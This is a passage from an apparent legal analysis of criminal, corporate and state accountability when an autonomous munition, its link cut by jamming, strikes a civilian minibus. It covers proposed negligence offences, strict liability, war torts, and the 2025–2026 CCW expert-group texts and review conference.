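Legislators could make that decision itself a crime. Some national laws already punish negligent supervision separately from the crimes it allows. Germany's code of crimes against international law makes it an offence for a military commander to fail, intentionally or negligently, to supervise a subordinate properly. The maximum sentence is five years in prison for an intentional failure and three for a negligent one. Canada has a separate offence for commanders who fail to control their forces properly. It covers criminal negligence in failing to know of a crime, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

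Neither law as it stands would make the brigade commander liable, because both require a subordinate to have committed a crime and the launch crew committed none. They are still useful models because they punish commanders for their own failure. Germany's lower maximum penalty for negligence also shows that a legislature can punish carelessness less severely than a deliberate atrocity.

Neha Jain's work helps explain what a new offence would need to cover. Her 2016 chapter on individual responsibility describes overlapping criminal and civil responsibility among the people involved with an autonomous weapon. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) summarises her distinction between two kinds of autonomy. A strongly autonomous machine acts for reasons of its own, so courts could use doctrines designed for people who commit crimes through others. An emergently autonomous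 machine responds to sensor data and probabilities in ways its users cannot fully predict. The munitions are of this second kind. Danaher explains that prosecutors would probably have to rely on recklessness or negligence for such weapons.

An offence of reckless deployment could have four elements:

1. The accused ordered or authorised the use of an autonomous weapon.
2. They knew of a substantial risk that it would attack civilians or civilian objects.
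3. Taking that risk was unjustified, given the military need and the precautions available.
4. The weapon attacked civilians or civilian objects.

Danaher points out that lawyers disagree about who decides whether a risk is substantial, and that commanders may accept risks that other people find shocking. If the accused's own judgment of the risk were decisive, the officers least concerned about civilians would have the best defence. The offence should therefore require the accused to know the facts that create the risk, but let the court decide how serious it was.

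The brigade commander knew that at least one wrong strike was more likely than not. Whether the risk to civilians was unjustified depends on what else the commander knew. If the staff had checked the area and found no civilian traffic, a court should acquit. If the commander had read the report of the evacuation route and launched without changing the plan, a court could convict them without proof that they wanted to hit a minibus or were virtually certain they would.

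If the report was on file but nobody had opened it, the failure is more likely to be negligence. Vuletić (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, proposes an offence of negligent deployment for this kind of failure, which national legislatures would adopt in similar terms. It would cover design, deployment and operational control, and would apply when negligence causes unlawful harm or a substantial risk of it. Vuletić would have courts ask:

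- whether the accused knew, or should have known, the weapon's limits
- whether they took reasonable steps to reduce the risk
- whether they monitored the weapon after deployment and responded to signs of trouble

On this account, someone is negligent only if a reasonable person would have foreseen the danger and the accused, given their education and experience, could have foreseen it too. This protects an officer whom the army never trained to understand the weapon. But Vuletić sometimes treats a failure to take precautions as evidence of recklessness even when the accused did not know of the danger but should have. A statute should distinguish recklessness from negligence.

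In a 2019 post for Rethinking SLIC, a blog on international crimes, Jindan-Karena Mann suggested adjusting the intent requirement so that courts could convict people who recklessly design or deploy these weapons. Amending Article 30 to do this would have effects beyond these weapons, because Article 30 is also the default rule for genocide and crimes against humanity. It would also be difficult, since such an amendment takes effect only after seven-eighths of the ICC's member states have ratified it.

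Adding a war crime to Article 8 is easier. The members added several war crimes in 2017, including the use of blinding laser weapons. Such an amendment applies only to members that accept it, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel do not belong to the court. Still, the amendment would make reckless deployment a crime within the ICC's jurisdiction. A general who knew of the brigade commander's plan and let it go ahead could then be liable as a superior, because a human subordinate would have committed a crime.

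National law is quicker to change, and many armed forces can already prosecute their own members for neglect of duty or negligent killing. But in 2010 Germany's federal prosecutor dropped the case against Colonel Georg Klein, who had ordered an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz. The strike killed scores of people. Klein believed only insurgents were there, and the prosecutor concluded that IHL permitted the attack and that it therefore could not be punished under ordinary homicide law. A homicide charge over the minibus would probably fail too, unless the order breached IHL, for instance because the staff had neglected precautions.

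The most serious objection to a negligence offence is that it could deter commanders from using weapons that might spare civilians. Danaher notes that every military operation carries some risk, so a low threshold for liability could discourage both the use and the development of autonomous weapons. Requiring that the risk be unjustified partly answers this objection, since a commander who chooses autonomous weapons because artillery would kill more people has a strong defence. Crootof worries that punishing negligence would make every commander a war criminal. A separate national offence largely answers this concern, because it can carry a shorter sentence and a less damning name.

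### Developers, buyers and officials who approve weapons

The people who built, bought or approved the munitions may have known more about their faults than the commander did. Bo, in *Are Programmers in or ‘out of’ Control?*, would trace responsibility back to programmers who could understand and foresee the risk that someone would commit a crime with the system. According to Swart (2023), in *Constructing “Electronic Liability” for International Crimes*, Corn would hold the officials who approve a weapon responsible but does not extend this to their technicians or legal advisers.

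In the minibus case, a developer who accurately reported the 2% error rate and explained how it was measured did nothing wrong, but one who knew that the rate rose to 30% in haze and left this out would be seriously to blame. A procurement officer who never asked how the munitions behaved in bad weather may have been negligent.

Present law makes these people hard to convict. Someone can be an accomplice only if a principal has committed a crime, and a war crime must be connected with an armed conflict. Mann points out that programmers usually finish their work before the conflict begins. This is less of an obstacle if a company updates the targeting software during the war, but most of the development will still have taken place in peacetime.

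*The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* (Winter, 2021) considers joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that holds people responsible for crimes that follow from a shared criminal plan. In 1999 the Yugoslavia tribunal extended the doctrine to crimes outside the plan that were a natural and foreseeable consequence of it. But developers who help an army destroy tanks have not joined a criminal plan. Scharf and Bazzy add that the ICC has never applied the extended form, and that the UN-backed tribunal in Cambodia found no basis for that form in the customary law of 1975.

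An offence of breaching specific duties would work better than any of these doctrines. A national legislature could punish anyone who conceals test results, certifies a weapon without the required tests or fails to report a known fault. Vuletić would also let courts convict companies, normally on the basis of a responsible person's fault, and try a company alone if that person has died or has immunity.

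Human Rights Watch objects that it would usually be unreasonable to punish programmers or manufacturers, because they may not have foreseen the unlawful attack. Swart adds that programmers write large systems in teams, and that perhaps no member knows the whole program. These are good reasons not to convict a programmer just because their code was in the munition. They don't apply to an engineer who signed a false test report, since the engineer only needed to know the test results to know that the report was false.

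Prosecutors may still choose the most convenient defendant. Bo recalls that one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, while its safety driver was allegedly streaming television on a phone. Investigators found failings by both the driver and Uber, but prosecutors charged only the driver. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, American prosecutors charged only one individual, a Boeing pilot accused of deceiving regulators about the flight-control software. A jury acquitted him in 2022. An offence based on named duties would at least make clear in advance whose decision the court must examine.

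Making developers liable may also help commanders take care. The commander can restrict the munitions to clear weather only if someone has told them that haze matters. The threat of prosecution gives testers a reason to report such problems. But if the law punished only those who knew of a fault, it could also tempt testers to test less, so the offence should also cover people who fail to carry out required tests.

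### Strict liability

A strict liability crime requires no proof of intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence about at least one part of the offence. In *A Taste of Armageddon*, Scharf and Bazzy identify Swart, and Williams and Westlake (2025), as the advocates of strict liability for war crimes involving AI. Neither proposal is mainly about commanders. Swart wants to convict the machine. Williams and Westlake would apply strict liability, which they borrow from the law of civil wrongs, to the developers of autonomous weapons, although they also speak of holding those who deploy the weapons accountable.

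Swart argues that lawmakers could make machines legal persons, since companies already are and New Zealand has given that status to land and rivers. States would amend the Rome Statute to let the ICC try machines. Prosecutors would have to show that a machine caused the harm but not that it had a guilty mind. The punishment might be a fine, along with guarantees that the harm would not happen again. People who directed the machine could still be liable.

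The munition that hit the minibus was destroyed in the explosion and had no assets, so someone else would have to pay any fine imposed on it. Swart expects the unseen manufacturer or programmer to bear the consequences. But if the aim is to make a company pay, a civil court can order that without convicting a machine. Swart supports the argument about deterrence with a passage from Judge Roger Traynor's separate opinion in a 1944 California case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. The passage concerns who should bear the cost of injuries from defective products, so it is a good argument for compensation but does not justify a criminal conviction.

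Williams and Westlake's proposal at least applies to people and firms that can respond to a penalty. According to Scharf and Bazzy, Williams and Westlake argue from the extended form of joint criminal enterprise that taking part in a collective system should be enough for guilt, whatever the individual intended. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine requires the crime to have been foreseeable, so it is not strict liability. They are right, so the proposal lacks a precedent for punishing a developer who could not have foreseen the attack.

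Strict liability could still extend to commanders. The best case for it is that they chose to use a dangerous weapon and that proof would be simple. Swart also warns that liability based on knowledge encourages people not to find out what a system does, and strict liability would remove that incentive. But liability for negligence removes most of it too, because a careful officer is expected to find out.

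Strict liability for commanders also violates the principle of no punishment without fault more clearly than any other proposal. Many countries accept strict liability for minor traffic offences, but resistance grows with the seriousness of the crime. In 2009 ICC judges held in the Bemba case that the Rome Statute "does not endorse the concept of strict liability". Chatham House, a London policy institute, likewise says in a report on cyber-enabled crimes that the label "international crime" is so grave that it weighs against liability without fault. An officer's decision to use a dangerous weapon is not enough to establish fault, since war requires officers to use such weapons and the decision may have been right.

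### Which rules would make commanders more careful

The table shows how rules aimed at commanders would apply to four versions of the minibus strike. In all four, jamming cut the link and no emergency justified the launch.

| Rule | Sound tests, freak failure | No test data | Second release after a wrong hit | Town full of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present Rome Statute | Acquit | Acquit | Acquit | Arguable |
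| Digital subordinates, keeping the effective control test | Acquit | Acquit | Acquit | Acquit |
| Reckless deployment | Acquit | Convict if the commander knew the data were missing | Convict if the commander knew of the first hit | Convict |
| Negligent deployment | Acquit | Convict | Convict | Convict |
| Strict liability for commanders | Convict | Convict | Convict | Convict |

A rule encourages care only if taking care improves the commander's chance of acquittal. Under strict liability it does, to some extent. If the brigade commander cuts the error rate from 2% to 1% by waiting for clear weather, the chance of at least one wrong target in 40 engagements falls from 55% to 33%. But if every wrong target is a civilian vehicle, even this careful commander has a one in three chance of being criminally liable.

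The commander could avoid that risk by using another weapon. At a 1% error rate, the munitions would kill 3.6 civilians on average if each wrong target holds nine people and all of them die. Suppose an artillery attack on the same vehicles would kill 12 civilians nearby, which the commander reasonably considers proportionate. Strict liability that applied only to autonomous weapons would encourage the commander to choose the artillery, although it would kill more than three times as many civilians. Under an offence of reckless or negligent deployment, the commander could use the munitions without fear of conviction if the remaining risk was justified.

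Strict liability would also make it easier for a government to shift blame onto an officer. It could issue badly tested munitions, let a court convict the officer who launched them, and present the matter as settled. A negligence trial would make this harder, because the officer could defend themselves by showing what the army had failed to test or disclose.

These rules will change little if commanders don't expect to be prosecuted. The armed force that issued the weapon would often decide whether to prosecute, and it may prefer a quiet reprimand. An offence is easier to enforce if the law also requires the brigade to record the test results it received, the limits it set and the reports it checked before launch. Without such records, a commander who never opened the evacuation report could claim to have read it and judged the road empty.

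## Legal responses that bind states or require human control

Most proposals for convicting the brigade commander fail if the prosecution cannot prove fault. Two other responses do not depend on the commander's guilt. One makes the state pay for the nine deaths. The other forbids armed forces from giving up control over their weapons, so a commander who pleads lack of control may be admitting a breach.

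### The army's acts are the state's acts

A state is responsible under international law for conduct that is attributed to it and breaches one of its obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. The conduct of a state's organs, including its army, counts as the state's own, even when soldiers acting in their official role exceed their authority or disobey orders.

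Article 91 of Additional Protocol I contains a similar rule for war, making a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". A party that violates the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions must also pay compensation "if the case demands". The United States never joined the Protocol but accepted a nearly identical rule in the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907.

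The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, applied the rule to Uganda in 2005. Ugandan troops had killed civilians and looted in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court held Uganda responsible whether or not the troops had disobeyed instructions. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million.

Attribution is therefore easy in the minibus case, because the brigade launched the munitions and the launch was an act of the state whether or not anyone could steer them afterwards. The government could not avoid responsibility by proving that the commander had ignored a written limit on the munitions' use, because the commander was still one of its own officers. That proof might, however, help a court-martial convict the commander.

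It would be harder to hold the launching state responsible if the enemy had hijacked the munition instead of jamming its link. The launch would still be the brigade's act, but steering the munition into the minibus would be the enemy's. The state might then be responsible only for using a weapon it knew was easy to hijack.

In 2022, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons affirmed that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including acts that involve these weapons, according to the group's report as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS concludes 2022 work*. States still disagree about which acts are wrongful.

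### Why the Nicaragua test does not apply

"Effective control" has another meaning in the law of state responsibility, which also fits this case poorly. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua argued that the United States was responsible when the contras killed civilians. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States would be responsible for those killings only if it had effective control of the operations in which they took place, and that the evidence did not show this. The court did not need this test for operations that the United States had carried out through its own personnel.

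The Nicaragua test determines when a state is responsible for the conduct of people who do not belong to its organs. The brigade belongs to a state organ, so nobody has to prove that the state controlled it during the attack. The test does not cover the munition either, because the munition is the brigade's equipment, not an outside group. If a court applied the test to it anyway, the state would escape responsibility whenever the link to the munition failed, and governments could protect themselves from claims by buying weapons that nobody can recall.

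The test would matter if the state had given the munitions to a militia that then launched them. The families would have to show that the state directed or controlled that operation, for instance by choosing the search area. In 1999 the Yugoslavia tribunal used a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it for state responsibility. Both tests concern the state's control over the militia.

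### Whether an honest mistake breaches IHL

The families' claim could fail on the second condition, a breach. The law of state responsibility has no general requirement of fault, so whether a state of mind matters depends on the particular obligation. Whether the state owes the families anything therefore depends on which side is right about mistaken attacks.

The narrowest reading of the ban on attacking civilians covers only deliberate attacks. On that reading, the minibus strike would not violate the ban, although it might violate the duty to take precautions. On the strictest reading, an army that hits a civilian vehicle has attacked a civilian object, whatever it believed the vehicle to be. This would give the families the strongest claim, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 57, which requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets. Limiting the duty to what is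 feasible would mean little if an attacker who had done everything feasible still broke the law. The text better supports an intermediate reading, under which an honest mistake is not a breach if the attackers had taken the precautions that the law requires.

In June 1998, during the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, Eritrean aircraft bombed a neighbourhood in the Ethiopian town of Mekele, killing dozens of civilians, including children at a school. Eritrea said its target had been the airport. After the war ended in 2000, a claims commission examined the attack. It was not persuaded that Eritrea had deliberately attacked the neighbourhood, but in 2004 it held Eritrea liable because its air force had not taken all feasible precautions. The commission did not have to convict a pilot or decide who had made the error.

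The same reasoning would help the families of the nine if the report of the evacuation route had been filed but never opened. The state would then have breached its duty of precautions, even if no court could convict the commander of a war crime. If the munitions had passed sound tests and one failed unforeseeably, the state would probably owe nothing, except on the strictest reading.

A claim against the state also allows a court to consider several failures together, even if no one person knew about all of them. Suppose the testers never tried the munition in haze, the buyers never asked about haze, and the brigade launched it on a hazy day. Each of them might have a fair defense to a criminal charge, but the state's defense is weaker because all of them were acting for it. This approach suits the Patriot cases, in which no single crew could see the danger.

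States sometimes pay compensation without resolving whether they broke the law. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians who died when the Vincennes shot down Flight 655. It did not admit liability, and it never withdrew the finding that the crew had not been negligent.

### War torts

Crootof's 2016 article addresses the unpredictability of autonomous weapons by arguing that states should be strictly liable for the "war torts" these weapons cause. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation, and Crootof defines a war tort as a serious violation of IHL that makes a state responsible. Under strict liability, the claimant would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm or was careless. As with a company that stores explosives, the reasoning is that whoever chooses an unusually dangerous activity should pay when it goes wrong.

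A 1972 treaty on space objects is a precedent. Under it, a state that launches a space object is liable for damage the object does on the ground, without proof of fault, and being unable to control the object is no defence. In 1978 Soviet engineers could not control a falling satellite with a nuclear reactor, and it broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The Soviet Union later paid Canada C$3 million.

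The 2016 proposal may not cover the hardest case, a freak failure of the weapon. If an honest mistake does not violate IHL, such a failure may not be a war tort, and strict liability for violations would not help the victims. Crootof closed this gap in a second article, published in 2022, by proposing that states be required to pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts of war.

The wider version also gives armies more reason to choose the weapon that kills fewer civilians. On the assumptions used earlier, the brigade's 40 munitions would kill 3.6 civilians on average at a 1% error rate, while artillery would kill 12. If the state had to pay only for harm from autonomous weapons, the artillery would look cheaper. If it had to pay $300,000 for every civilian death, compensation would be $3.6 million for the artillery and $1.08 million for the munitions.

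The $300,000 figure is what the United States agreed in 1996 to pay for each wage-earning victim of Flight 655. Germany paid only about $5,000 per victim after Colonel Klein's 2009 air strike near Kunduz. The amount affects whether preventing deaths saves a state money. Suppose an army plans 100 operations like the brigade's, and better testing costing $20 million would cut the munitions' error rate from 2% to 1%. The tests would save an expected 360 lives, which would reduce compensation by $108 million at $300,000 per death but by only $1.8 million at $5,000. A treasury official who cared only about money would approve the tests at the higher rate and refuse them at the lower one.

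Under a war tort, a claims body could order payment without finding that the brigade commander did anything wrong, so the objection that criminal strict liability punishes people without fault is much weaker here. Paying the families would not protect the commander from prosecution. The risk is that a government will pay, call the matter closed and never find out why the munition targeted a minibus. The duty to pay would therefore have to come with a duty to investigate and publish the cause.

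### Immunity, secret evidence and the lack of a court

Even a family with a good claim may have no court to bring it to. Their own country's courts usually cannot hear a case against a foreign state over its military operations, because international law gives that state immunity. Italian courts tried to make an exception for claims over massacres and deportations to forced labour by German forces in the Second World War. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity, despite the gravity of the crimes and even though many had taken place on Italian soil.

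Immunity does not prevent people from suing a state in its own courts, but those courts are often reluctant to hold it liable. Relatives of people killed in the strike Klein ordered sued Germany, and in 2016 its Federal Court of Justice held that German law on official liability did not cover combat operations abroad. Dutch judges have been more willing to hold their state liable. In 2022 a court in The Hague found the Netherlands liable for bombing a farmhouse compound near Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007, because the state had not sufficiently justified treating it as a military target.

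The Chora case depended on evidence that only the armed forces had, and an autonomous weapon would add software logs, training data and test reports. A government can keep these secret on security grounds, and the manufacturer may call them trade secrets. In 1949, however, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on inference in a case about mines that had damaged its warships in Albanian waters, because Albania controlled the place where the proof would be. A court could similarly draw inferences against an army that withholds a munition's logs. Strict liability would help more, since the families would need to prove only whose munition it was and what it did.

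The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have consented. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain took Iran to the court in 2023 for shooting down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, which killed 176 people. They could do this because Iran had joined a treaty on the safety of civil aviation, but no similar treaty covers minibuses.

States can create a special body for claims, but they rarely do so unless one side has lost or both have agreed to peace. The UN Compensation Commission paid $52.4 billion in compensation for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which the Security Council ordered Iraq to fund from its oil revenue. A permanent member of the council could veto such an arrangement for its own wars. A war torts treaty without a court and a fund would therefore give the families of the nine a right they probably could not enforce.

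### How a duty to keep control changes the plea

Suppose a city requires people to keep their dogs on a lead in its parks. An owner whose loose dog bites a child cannot use the defence that it was too far away to restrain, because the city prohibits letting dogs run beyond restraint.

A duty to keep control over a weapon would work in the same way. Today a prosecutor must prove what the brigade commander intended or knew about civilians, and the jamming helps the defence. If the law also prohibited launching munitions that nobody can stop, the prosecutor could instead prove that the commander launched such munitions, and a commander who pleaded that nobody could recall them would be admitting that they were prohibited.

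States agreed to a rule of this kind in 1907, when they banned laying unanchored contact mines at sea unless the mines became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. The rule allowed sailors to lose control of their mines but limited how long the mines could stay dangerous afterwards.

A state might answer a claim under such a rule with its own version of the commander's plea. The International Law Commission's articles excuse a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation, unless the state assumed the risk of that event. An army that sends munitions into an area where it expects jamming has assumed the risk of losing its link to them.

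Whether the brigade breaches a rule requiring human control depends partly on what people must control. If someone must be able to stop the weapon until it strikes, the jamming would put the brigade in breach. If the rule instead requires control over the weapon's effects, the commander might comply before launch by choosing a small area and a short flight. The ICRC interprets existing law in the second way. Its delegate said that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). On this view, losing the link is not a breach if the limits set beforehand were good enough.

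### The ICRC's paper and the experts' text

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 it drafted elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to comply with international law, and lists five measures for achieving it. The table applies these measures to the minibus strike.

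| Measure in the December 2025 draft | The minibus strike |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | Met if someone made the assessment before the order |
| Effects that users can adequately anticipate and control, including through limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Partly met: armoured vehicles only, 36 square kilometres and at most 40 attacks, but with a known 2% error rate |
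| No significant change to mission parameters by the system without human intervention | Met, because the target profile stayed the same |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Jamming ruled out deactivation by the crew, so it depends on whether the munitions could disable themselves |
| A defined perimeter and use only against military objects | Met in the order, but the munition hit a civilian vehicle |

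A commander could satisfy most of this list and still kill the people in the minibus. The most important problem is the "and/or" in the fourth measure, which allows a weapon that nobody can recall as long as it can disable itself. The draft does not specify when it must do so. A munition that keeps searching for targets for an hour after losing its communications link and then destroys itself would arguably comply.

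In a working paper of August 2026, the ICRC commented on a later draft and asked states to keep the detailed measures on control, the ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and a requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Neither proposal would have made the brigade's order unlawful, because the commander sent the munitions after armoured vehicles. The predictability requirement would do more to protect people in minibuses, since it concerns how often the weapon confuses one vehicle with another.

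The ICRC paper concentrates on preventing wrongful strikes and proposes no new rule on who should answer for them. The December draft has a part on accountability, which affirms that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines. It says states "must ensure individual accountability" in accordance with their obligations under IHL, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. It also requires states to have internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations. None of this creates a crime or lowers the mental element of an existing one, so it would not make the brigade commander easier to convict.

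The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or the design and development of the weapons. These deletions include the requirement that would have helped most in the minibus case. The text also refers only to IHL, where earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole.

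The final text also changed the earlier drafts' "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty asked states to attach "human" to both nouns. Israel preferred the new order because the old one could suggest continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Britain also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. The new wording makes it easier to argue that software limits set before launch provide enough control.

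The definition of the weapons is broader. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that it covers a combination of weapons and technology "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair stated for the record that this capability matters, not the purpose for which the system was designed. The brigade commander therefore could not avoid the rules by saying that the munitions were meant to have an operator and became autonomous only because of jamming.

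The chair also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon clearly falls within the definition only when it is used against a class. "Armoured vehicles in this area" is a class, so the definition covers the minibus case. The rules might not cover a commander who had located one tank company and sent the munitions after it, although a jammed munition could just as easily mistake a passing minibus for one of those tanks.

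### What the states want

Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with IHL, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Letting each state decide would defeat the purpose of a duty to keep control, because a state could define control as the decision to launch. Every launched weapon would then count as under control, and no commander could breach the duty by losing control of one.

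At the same meeting, the United States praised the adopted paragraphs on control and human judgement as "critical advances". It asked for several more years of expert work on how existing IHL applies, and for voluntary exchanges among states about their practice. In March, ThePrint had reported that the United States and Russia opposed new binding instruments because they considered existing law sufficient. It is sufficient in the case of the unopened evacuation report, since ignoring the report already breaches the duty of precautions. Existing law is less clear about a commander who checks everything and then releases a munition that nobody can stop for the next hour.

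Other governments object to particular duties. Singapore opposed a proposal that people should keep the ability to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", calling this impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The objection is sound for a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles, but not for a munition that circles over roads for an hour. A treaty could set different rules for the two. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control create no legal standard beyond existing IHL. Canada did not regard the measures as obligations that must all be met together, while the ICRC wanted all of them as a minimum.

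States that want a treaty say that control is needed to identify who is responsible. Panama told the group that without human control it would be hard to determine who answers for a violation or a war crime. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), from a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, goes further, saying that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That claim is too strong, because a state can owe compensation for a weapon that nobody could steer, and a commander can be at fault for launching it. Panama's argument is better, because if a rule names the person who must keep control, investigators also know whom to question when control is lost.

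Estimates of support for a treaty vary because campaigners count different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 130 countries that favour a binding instrument. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 that supported moving to negotiations. Seventy of these are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties, but the convention works by consensus.

### The November 2026 conference

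The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. A clear majority backed it early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, meaning states had not agreed on them. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

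Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts agree on the result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. According to Jurist, the expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

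The decision gives the brigade commander no new duty, and any one of the 128 parties can still block a binding protocol in 2028. States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. It would bind only the states that joined, and Russia and the United States probably would not join. Members can also leave. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced their withdrawal from the mine treaty in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack.

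### A control rule in the brigade

A treaty binds states, so a duty to keep control would apply to the commander through national law and military orders. The mine treaty, for example, requires its members to impose penal sanctions on people who do what it prohibits, and it prohibits any use of the mines, whether or not one explodes. An older CCW protocol on mines also requires penal sanctions, but only for people who violate it and wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians. If a treaty on autonomous weapons followed the older protocol, the prosecutor would still have to prove the commander's state of mind about the minibus.

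Suppose instead that the treaty were modelled on the mine ban, and that the commander's state had made it a crime to launch munitions that keep attacking for more than ten minutes after losing their link. The prosecutor would need the order, the munition's specifications and proof that the commander knew those specifications. The offence would be complete at launch, even if the munitions hit only tanks, and the jamming would not help the defence. It would be a lesser offence than a war crime, and the commander would not be convicted of killing the nine.

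If the munitions had a ten-minute timer and it failed, a commander who had checked it would have complied with the rule, and the families' claim would be against the state. The rule also wouldn't help if the munition found the minibus in the third minute. Armies also have a serious objection, which is that an enemy with a jammer can defeat all 40 munitions if they disarm themselves when they lose their link. A longer limit would preserve more of their military value but put more civilians at risk, and states would have to settle that tradeoff in the text instead of leaving it to a brigade commander under fire.

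Breaking a written limit could affect a commander's career even if it were not a criminal offence. American forces punished personnel who they found had broken existing rules in the attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, and Israeli forces did the same after the attack on the World Central Kitchen convoy. An investigator could compare a ten-minute limit with the launch order, and would then find it harder to call the strike an honest mistake.

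A badly drafted rule could make the operator's position worse. If it required only that a human be "in control", an army could comply by assigning one soldier with an abort button to watch 40 video feeds. If a munition dived at a minibus, that soldier would formally be in control but might have only two seconds to stop it. The rule would need to specify how many munitions one person may supervise, what that person must be able to see and how long they must have to stop an attack.
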